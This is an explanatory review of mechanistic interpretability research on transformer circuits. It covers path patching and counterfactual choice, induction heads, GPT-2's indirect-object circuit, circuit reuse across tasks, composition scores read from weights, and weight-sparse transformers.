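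*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the two directions in real models. It proves that the gap disappears if everything downstream behaves linearly between the two runs, and it gives a bound on the gap that shrinks as the reference and counterfactual activations get closer. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When three random names replaced the names in the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. These results are for whole heads, but the threshold example shows that the same problem affects edges.

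A trained network can also contain two routes into one step. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied language models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. One first-layer head attended to the token before the mask and another to the token after it. Both heads fed the same copying step, so the drops in score from removing each head separately could add up to more than the model's total score on the task.

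### Induction heads

The best-known claim about one head feeding another concerns repeated text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high confidence because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In general, if B followed A earlier in the text, a model predicts B when A appears again.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues explained with two attention heads how a model can predict B after the second A in the sequence A B … A. A *previous-token head* in an early layer attends from B to the preceding token and writes into the residual stream at B's position that this token was A. An *induction head* in a later layer works at the second A. Its query matches keys at positions that follow an A, so it attends to B and copies B to the output through its value input. The crucial edge runs from the previous-token head to the induction head's key.

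*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because B and the second A at first have no information in common, so an earlier head has to move the identity of A to B's position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this as the prototypical circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the account on a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer (0.0) and two induction heads in the second (1.5 and 1.6). On the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts that the model hadn't seen in training, they measured the absolute change in loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than the hypothesis that the two induction heads don't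 matter, and 100% if it reproduces the original loss on every example.

The two-head account makes one claim about each input of the induction heads:

- The value input depends only on the token at B's position, read directly from the stream, with no help from first-layer heads. This explained 64.1%.
- The query input depends only on the current token, again read directly. This explained 48.7%.
- The key input depends only on the previous-token head. This explained about 53%.

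Each of these tests restricted only one of the three inputs. Restricting all three at once reduced the proportion explained to 28.2%.

The researchers then looked for what was missing. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so part of their output is a transformed copy of the token there. An induction head could learn to read both this copy and the original. Allowing these same-position routes raised the figure for the value input to 86.2% and for the query input to 72.6%. The figure for the key input barely rose, to 55.8%, even though the revised version let every first-layer head pass on the token before B.

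This suggested that the key also used older tokens. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a phrase instead of a single word. The researchers let the query and key use a window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well, and the joint figure rose again.

Finally, they looked at individual words that the restricted model predicted badly. These were often names, such as "Newport", that had appeared earlier in the text, regardless of which word preceded them this time. Head 1.5 apparently also follows a cruder rule, which they call parroting, that some words are likely to recur once they have occurred. Parroting requires the key to carry the token's own identity, so they added the paths that carry this information to the key of head 1.5.

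| Paths allowed into the induction heads | Proportion explained jointly |
|---|---|
| Two-head account | 28.2% |
| With same-position routes through first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| With a three-token window for matching | 55.2% |
| With parroting by head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The textbook account does badly here mainly because it leaves out most of the connections that feed these heads. The results give no evidence that the edge from the previous-token head to the key is false.

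The 28% figure covers every token of ordinary text, including many where there is nothing to copy, and the heads have other functions, so it doesn't measure how well the account explains induction alone. With the three-token window, the unexplained effect was 0.219 out of 0.907 on tokens where induction helps (about 76% explained) and 0.777 out of 1.444 on repeated words more generally (about 46% explained). The baseline for the full dataset in this comparison differs from the one in the main test, so the contrast between the two groups is safer to use than either figure. All of these results come from one small model, and the researchers chose each refinement after seeing where the previous version failed.

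The central edge also appears in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for heads that feed the keys of the model's induction heads and found two main ones, 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mostly to the previous token. They found no significant effect through the queries, although other researchers had described a query-based version of the mechanism in GPT-2.

The evidence is thinner for larger models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, cut its accuracy on artificial induction prompts from 4.05% to zero, and removing nine from OLMo 1B cut it from 1.00% to zero. Removing comparable random heads did not lower accuracy. But both models almost never succeeded even before any heads were removed, and removing whole heads doesn't test a single connection. The number of heads suggests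 that the single previous-token head in the textbook diagram is really a group of heads.

The receiving end may have several parts too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that the heads that copy single tokens are mostly different from those that copy whole concepts, and the two kinds tend to lie at different depths.

### How the counterfactual decides which edges appear

Path patching, like activation patching, can show an effect only if the sender's output differs between the two prompts, no matter how much the receiver depends on that output.

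Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated this with attention heads in GPT-2 small. They used the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N runs from 0 to 100 and the model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger one. For each of the 144 heads, they replaced the activations along the paths through that head with those from a prompt with a different N. When they added random noise to the input instead, more heads looked important.

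A head's measured effect can depend on whether the intervention uses noise or activations from another prompt. The model normally continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Noise in head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and noise in head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. With activations from a prompt containing a different number, the figures were 88.0% and 88.3%. The researchers speculate that these heads help to recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which is true of both prompts. Intervening on all the heads at once gave 88.1% with the other prompt's activations and 26.9% with noise.

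Both results are correct. The swap tests which heads use the particular value of N, and paths through very few heads were enough to explain most of its effect. A hypothesis that treated only heads 8.8 and 9.1 as important recovered 72.8% of the effect, and one with eight heads recovered 98.0%. Testing how the model recognises a number would require a counterfactual that doesn't contain a number.

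Induction offers a sharper case, because recent studies use different counterfactuals for the same behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the researchers replace every B with a third word and keep the repeated pattern. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they leave the first part of the sequence alone and replace the later tokens that should trigger the match. If the two-head account is right, each choice can expose a different edge into the induction head. Writing X for the replacement:

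| Reference: A B … A | What changes for the induction head | Edge that can show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| A X … A | The token it copies | From B's token to the value |
| A B … X | What it looks for | From the last token to the query |
| X B … A | What its key says came before B | From the previous-token head to the key |

Neither of the two published counterfactuals matches the last row. When only B changes, the previous-token head's output at that position still encodes an A. When only the later tokens change, nothing at the earlier positions can change, because information in these models flows only forward. Under either counterfactual, the best-known edge in the field could look unimportant at the position where it operates. Wang and colleagues could detect it because they replaced all the names in the sentence, including the first occurrence of the repeated one.

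Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar disappearance when they changed the counterfactual for those sentences. When the counterfactual used three random names, one induction head ranked second among all 144 heads. When they instead swapped the two names, so that one name still repeated, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

The choice of how to alter the input doesn't always matter this much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, compared four methods, including masking and shuffling, and concluded that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. But it compared components rather than edges, and a head can stay in the circuit while the edges into it change.

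A good counterfactual takes work to design because it has to remove one piece of information, keep the rest, and usually line up with the reference prompt token by token. *Beyond Patching* notes that this is feasible for sentences built from a template but much harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in finding circuits that tested all entries with the same counterfactual for each input. This makes the entries comparable, but an edge that the chosen counterfactual can't reveal will be missing from all of them.

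## What does the wiring of a real behaviour look like?

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace a whole route through GPT-2 small, from the names in the sentence about Mary and John to the model's prediction. They chose this task because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The prompts came from 15 templates and used both orders of the two names, so a model that always chose the first name would often be wrong. The model's average logit difference on these prompts is 3.56.

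The researchers searched backward, first for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on until they reached the names. At each stage they patched one sender at a time, using sentences with three unrelated names as counterfactuals. They published most of the effects as colours in heat maps, so only some edges have exact figures.

### From the answer back to the names

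Besides "Mary", four tokens matter in the example sentence: the first "John", the word "went" after it, the second "John", and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

Only a few heads have a large direct effect on the logits. Replacing the signal from heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference. From the final token, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit, with a correlation above 0.81, so Wang and colleagues named them name movers. Replacing the signal from heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when they are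 wrong.

Since a name mover copies whatever it attends to, something must direct its attention to "Mary". The researchers found four heads that feed the name movers' queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching any of these connections significantly lowered the logit difference. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". The four heads therefore normally steer attention away from the repeated name. They are called S-inhibition heads because that name is the subject of the second clause.

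The edge itself doesn't show what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers. It could be "avoid the name John" or "avoid the position where John first appeared". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

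logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T,

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Adding words at the start of the sentence left the result almost unchanged, at 3.57, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two Johns.

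The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, but their output contains the position of the first. Earlier heads must therefore have written that information at the second "John". The researchers used path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads at that token with a significant effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which they call duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads and attend to "went".

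When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these earlier heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that fall. The name signal probably reaches the S-inhibition heads by another route. They could read it directly from the second "John", although the experiment doesn't test this.

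Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also feed the keys, but they hinder the model there while helping it through another input. A diagram with a single arrow from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads would not show this. The researchers found no significant effect through the queries.

The last step back is the familiar edge from the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, to the induction heads' keys, here at "went". But later heads use the induction heads' output differently in this circuit, to locate the first "John" and to detect that the name has occurred before.

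The final list has 26 heads in seven classes. The right-hand column gives the circuit's logit difference after the researchers removed that row's whole class, compared with about 3.1 for the full circuit. These figures measure the importance of the heads, not of single edges.

| Class | Heads | Feeds | Logit difference without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of induction heads | 1.31 |
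| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Values and keys of S-inhibition heads | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Values and keys of S-inhibition heads | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of name movers | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits, against the right name | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, mainly once the name movers are gone | Not reported |

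Wang and colleagues' paper lists 26 attention heads in the circuit, although the abstract in a conference listing gives 28. The paper also describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model, but that figure counts each head separately at every token. If each head is counted once, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

### Which arrows did the researchers test?

Path patching supports every link on the main route from the previous-token heads to the logits, but the evidence is stronger for links between classes of heads than for links between individual heads. The researchers changed one sender at a time but all the receivers in a class together. Their four tests of the S-inhibition heads therefore cover twelve possible connections to the three name movers, and they don't show whether head 7.3, for example, feeds all three or only one.

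Other parts of the diagram are inferred. Wang and colleagues did not trace what feeds the name movers' values, because these heads appear to simply copy the token they attend to. They also did not trace the keys, arguing that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not experimental tests. For the negative and backup name movers, the study reports path patching into the logits but no equivalent search for the heads that feed their queries.

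The evidence for the start of the route is also indirect. The duplicate-token heads attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence, even in random text, which suggests that they detect repetition. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to examine the heads' weights to confirm how the heads match tokens and whether they copy the earlier token's position.

The paper also shows that the case study by Mechanistic Validity is wrong to list the edge from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads as not directly patched. Wang and colleagues path-patched every head at the second "John" into the S-inhibition heads' values, and they report the results in a heat map and the accompanying text. An appendix reports the same experiment for the keys.

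Mechanistic Validity's page about connectomic claims correctly treats the edge as path-patched but gets the heads wrong. It names 5.1 and 5.5 as the duplicate-token heads, but 5.1 isn't in the circuit and 5.5 is an induction head. It also lists 7.10 and 8.11 among the S-inhibition heads, though neither is in the circuit, and omits 7.9.

The page's other evidence is a composition score for queries and keys and a change in the later head's attention. This doesn't match the experiment either, because Wang and colleagues found that the values mattered most, and values don't affect where the later head attends.

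### What the circuit leaves out

All 26 nodes are attention heads. The MLP layers stay in place as black boxes, although the model's performance depends on them. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, and removing only the first had a similar effect. They focused on attention heads because only heads move information between tokens, so the graph shows where information goes but not all the processing along the way.

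The diagram does noticeably worse when its arrows are tested as well as its heads. Variengien, one of the paper's co-authors, later ran this test by giving the routes outside the diagram an input with different names, while allowing the MLP layers to operate on every route inside it. The average logit difference fell to 1.85, or 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points across prompts. In the paper's test, which removed the other heads but kept all the connections among the 26, the circuit retained 87%. Missing arrows may not account for the whole gap, because the two tests used different substitute values and the 87% depends on the method of ablation.

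Wang and colleagues found signs that their circuit was missing parts. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have about the same effect. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found mixed sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the full model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's normal logit difference.

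The researchers could still use the graph to guess where the model would fail. If the model avoids names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead gave an error rate of only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. This is modest evidence for the circuit because, as the researchers admit, someone could have thought of these examples without it. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

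### The same heads in a second task

A wiring diagram would be of limited use if a model had separate wiring for every kind of sentence. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, does. They first repeated the search on sentences about two names and found the same main stages as in GPT-2 small. (Mechanistic Validity's case study still lists GPT-2 medium as untested.) However, the negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer, while GPT-2 medium's negative mover, head 19.1, helps the model by attending only to the repeated name and lowering its logit.

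In the second task, the prompt starts with a worked example. It then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching again led back from the logits to mover heads, which here copy colours. Two of them, 15.14 and 16.15, contributed 28% and 13% of the logit difference, and both also copy names in the other task. At the start of the circuit, duplicate-token and induction heads again detect a repetition, this time of the object's name. The circuits differ in the middle, where the mover heads' queries now depend mainly on heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers. These heads collect information from the question and direct the movers towards the right colour,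 whereas the inhibition heads in the name task direct them away from the wrong name. Preventing the content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%.

Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage and found that the two tasks shared 25 of 32, or 78%. This figure counts shared heads, so it can overstate how similar the wiring is. The seven heads that differ include the ones that feed the movers' queries, so one of the most important edges in the original circuit has a different sender in the second task.

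The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. Replacing their signal to the movers' queries improved the logit difference by about 1–3%. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the connection still worked and lacked only a useful signal, so they forced three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and the negative mover to put half their attention on each of the two wrong colours.

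Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%. As expected from the circuit for names, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

The experimenters had to specify which colours were wrong when they intervened on the heads, so the accuracy doesn't show that the model could have solved the task unaided. The movers' response is more informative, because it suggests that the connection from inhibition heads to movers remains available in the second task, even though it normally does little there. However, the intervention changed whole heads rather than just one path, so some of the effect may have travelled by other routes.

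Reuse has limits even within GPT-2 medium. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a later year also belonged to the circuit for names, as did 4 of the 16 in the circuit for capital cities. In larger models, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the logits in the name task with the top ten in the colour task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads in both models still acted as movers. A model can therefore use a similar procedure for two tasks but carry it out with different heads.

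### Wiring in newer models

The method is still in use on models far larger than GPT-2 small. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, applied it to CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B, released in 2023 and 2024. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then change them, for example with "Put the watch into Box 1", before ending with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers traced one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects that a "put" instruction adds. Both have four groups of heads, which follow a scheme from earlier research on prompts without changes:

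| Group | Where it looks | What it feeds | Heads in CodeLlama-13B (description / put) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From the last token to the object | Logits | 45 / 37 |
| B | From the last token to the box number in the question | Queries of group A | 26 / 20 |
| C | From the box number in the question to its earlier mention | Values of group B | 25 / 40 |
| D | From that earlier mention to the phrase about the box | Values of group C | 10 / 21 |

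The circuit resembles the one in GPT-2 small. Heads near the end copy a word from the prompt, and earlier heads control which word they copy by feeding into their queries. Group B again mainly passes on the object's position in the list, rather than its identity. When Tang and colleagues patched in middle-layer activations from a prompt with different objects in a different order, the model named the object in its own prompt at the position the answer held in the other prompt.

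Individual arrows have become much less specific. The arrow from group B to group A in the description circuit covers 26 × 45 = 1,170 pairs of heads, minus any that the order of layers rules out. The equivalent arrow in GPT-2 small, from S-inhibition heads to name movers, covers 12 pairs.

The number of heads also depends on a cutoff. Tang and colleagues ranked the heads at each stage and kept those that came before the effects levelled off. In Gemma-2-2B, this rule selected only two heads for group B of the "put" circuit, and the circuit couldn't reproduce the model's behaviour well enough. They then added heads to the groups one at a time until the circuit reached 90% of the model's performance, which brought group B to four heads.

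The description and "put" circuits share a fair number of heads in groups A and B but very few in C and D. To test whether the heads that differ do the same job, Tang and colleagues replaced a group in one circuit with the corresponding group from the other. In CodeLlama-13B, the exchange worked best for group D, even though the circuits share very few heads there. Counting shared heads, as Merullo and colleagues did, would not reveal this similarity.

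The circuits explain how the model finds one object but not how it produces a complete list, because the researchers traced them on prompts where the model's first object was correct. On prompts with one "put" instruction, CodeLlama-13B named a correct object first in 91% of cases but listed the full contents of the box correctly in only about 19%.

Tang and colleagues could not find a comparable circuit for instructions that *remove* an object. Patching is poorly suited to this case because the correct result is the absence of a word, and many counterfactuals would describe impossible actions, such as removing an object that isn't there. When the team tested whether "remove" instructions also work by passing on a position, the intervention succeeded at most about 15% of the time.

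The researchers made more progress by training simple classifiers on the model's activations. These revealed a "remove" tag at the object's name in the instruction. Erasing the tag made the model name the object again, but erasing a similar signal at the box number did not. The model therefore seems to mark the object as removed regardless of which box the instruction mentions. If so, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should also suppress a hat in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake on 84% of the prompts designed to cause it, and Llama-3.1-70B on 49%. The researchers predicted the failure without knowing which heads read the tag.

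## Can connections be read from the weights?

The result of a path-patching experiment depends on the prompts and counterfactuals the experimenter chose. A trained model's weights are the same for every prompt, so a connection read directly from them wouldn't depend on those choices. Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to read connections from weights in 2021. It worked well in a very small model, but later researchers found strong connections in the weights that do nothing useful, and important connections that the simplest score misses.

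### Virtual weights

Suppose an early attention head feeds the keys of a later one. The early head multiplies its averaged value vector, z, by its output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream. The later head multiplies the stream by its key matrix W_K. The early head's contribution to the key is therefore

W_K (W_O z) = (W_K W_O) z.

The product W_K W_O depends only on the weights. The model doesn't store this matrix anywhere, but it behaves as if the matrix joined the two heads directly, so Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. W_O determines which directions of the stream the sender writes to, and W_K determines which directions the receiver reads from. If the two sets of directions are perpendicular, the product is zero and nothing passes directly from one head to the other. (As before, this treats layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling.)

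The same calculation fails for a route through an MLP layer, because the layer applies a nonlinear function between its input and output weights. A virtual weight therefore describes only the direct route. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues ran it, also includes routes through MLP layers, so it could find a large effect between two heads whose matrices barely overlap.

### Composition scores

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, too many for anyone to inspect a matrix for each. Elhage and colleagues reduce each product to a single number, the composition score, using two larger matrices per head. W_OV = W_O W_V covers everything a head does to the information it moves, from reading it at one token to writing it at another. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K combines queries and keys, since a key has an effect only if some query can match it. With ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of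 a matrix's squared entries, the three scores are

- key: ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)
- query: ‖W_QKᵀ W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)
- value: ‖W_OV′ W_OV‖ / (‖W_OV′‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the sender, and W_QK and W_OV′ belong to the receiver.

In a stream with only two dimensions, take a sender that writes only to direction 1, with a W_OV that has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Three possible receivers give these key scores:

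| The receiver's keys read | ‖W_QK W_OV‖ | ‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The last receiver picks up the sender's signal as fully as the first. It scores lower only because it also reads a direction that this sender doesn't use.

Matrices with no special relationship also score above zero. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any one of them. Randomly oriented matrices therefore score about 1/√d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, that is 0.036. In two dimensions it is 0.71, the same score as for the receiver that reads both directions. A raw score means little without this baseline, and Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

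They applied the scores to a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLP layers. Their published diagram showed one strong kind of connection, from a previous-token head in the first layer to the keys of the induction heads in the second. They later found that a bug had changed the order in which their software multiplied the matrices. The order does not affect the product's trace or nonzero eigenvalues, but it does change the norm, and the faulty score responded strongly to the induction connection while filtering out others. In the corrected diagram, that connection is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This agrees with the path patching by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that induction heads in another two-layer model match on more than one earlier token.

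A composition score has no sign and doesn't show what passes along the connection. A head that looks for repeated tokens and one that avoids them could both have a high key score. Elhage and colleagues therefore examined the product itself, multiplied on both sides by the token embeddings, which shows how strongly each token matches each token in the vocabulary. Its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads, as expected if tokens mostly match themselves. They consider this strong evidence, but not proof, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still give some tokens a negative match with themselves.

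Low scores for individual pairs also don't rule out that many weak connections matter together. Elhage and colleagues had to run the model on text to check this for the value connections. They froze its attention patterns and removed every path that passes through the values of two heads in succession, and the loss changed only a little.

### Strong weights with no useful effect

A virtual weight multiplies the sender's activation, so the signal depends on both. A connection with a large weight carries no signal on prompts where the sender is inactive. Even when a signal arrives, other inputs may outweigh it.

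Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give an example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". One route runs directly from the embedding of "IN" to the logits, and its largest virtual weight favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because the other routes give "utions" little support.

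Such weights arise because the model has to fit 4,096 tokens, along with everything else it represents, into a 256-dimensional stream, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Training can adjust the directions, but it can't set each resulting overlap separately. Turner and colleagues call the useless or harmful overlaps "interference weights".

They wrote out the model's virtual weights between tokens, positions, logits and the units that stand in for the MLP layer, about 331 million in total. They then used about 537 million tokens of text to estimate how much each weight changes the output probabilities. By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from the same token. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about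 3.3. Removing the smallest 70% instead raised the loss far more.

In some parts of the model, the largest weights were also the useful ones, but Turner and colleagues needed data to tell which parts these were. Even with data, they did not get a small graph, because 47.6% of the weights in a random sample helped the model on average. They suspect the model would look sparser if they divided it into different units.

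### A narrow channel behind a weak score

Averaging over a whole head causes the opposite error. Each head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 directions. Suppose a sender writes to all 64 equally strongly, a receiver reads 64 equally strongly, and they share only one direction. The product of their matrices has a norm of 1 and each head's matrix has a norm of 8, so the score is 1/64, or 0.016. This is less than half the score of random matrices, even though the signal in the shared direction arrives in full.

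In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) measured composition scores in GPT-2 small for the pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had connected by path patching in sentences about Mary and John. The scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. This weakens the case for the Mechanistic Validity site's use of high scores as supporting evidence for an edge.

Their solution was to split each head with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites its matrix as a sum of 64 simple ones:

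W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

Each term reads one direction and writes one direction, at a strength given by s. Scoring the terms separately reveals a narrow channel. In the invented example above, the shared term scores 0.125 and the other 63 score zero.

In the real model, when the terms of S-inhibition head 8.6 were paired with name mover head 9.9, one term scored five standard deviations above their average. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant term each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 fed the S-inhibition heads mainly through two terms. These channels can therefore use as few as one or two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

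Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights to test whether the model used the channels. They measured the difference between head 9.9's attention to "Mary" and its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring term from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only that term in each of the four heads, the difference fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. When they kept only the term with the largest s, which is the one the head writes most strongly, it fell to 0.04. The term a head writes most strongly may therefore have little to do with a particular connection.

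They also bypassed the heads' attention by replacing one head's output with a vector along its channel and varying the vector's length and sign. This switched the name mover's attention between the first and second name regardless of which was correct, so the channel carries a position. Wang and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by exchanging activations between sentences. Swapping only the channels' contents between closely matched prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5%, though the model changed its answer to the other name in only 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for the task by gradient descent did only somewhat better, reducing the logit difference by 111.5% and changing the answer in 45.1% of cases.

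The channels also matter outside sentences about two names. In another task, the prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. With three objects, setting three of the channels according to the correct object's place in the list raised GPT-2 small's accuracy from 64% to 86%. This required knowing the right answer, but it shows that later heads can use these few directions to select an item.

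The method missed the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5. No single term stood out for that edge, although Wang and colleagues had found by path patching that head 4.11 feeds the induction heads' keys. One possible reason is that representing the identity of the previous token, out of tens of thousands, takes many dimensions, whereas representing a position in a short list takes only one or two.

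*Talking Heads* also reports a single dominant channel in an S-inhibition head of Pythia-160m, a second small model, but the researchers first used path patching to find the head. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. These models have no single W_QK matrix, so Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query and key scores in the same way.

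### Models with mostly zero weights

Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by training a different kind of model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

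The nodes in these models are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. If the weight between two nodes is zero, they have no direct connection on any input. Patching experiments could not establish this, however many were run.

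To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learned a mask that keeps or deletes each node. A deleted node was fixed at its average value over the training text. They searched for the smallest set of nodes that still achieved a loss of 0.15 on the task, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. At any given loss on the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

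The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one or two brackets at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close two brackets after a flat list by putting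 unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

Even here, the weights alone don't identify the circuit for a task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task, but they doubt that anyone could easily trace the bracket circuit from the weights alone. The six channels in that circuit have 283 edges, and the parts they left out of their simplified account add another 1,217.

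Their pruning method deletes nodes rather than edges, so, like the test Wang and colleagues used, it doesn't show that each remaining edge matters. The researchers also had to rescale the pruned models' final logits, and they aren't sure this is justified. They say full confidence in the circuits would require a stricter test than replacing nodes with averages.

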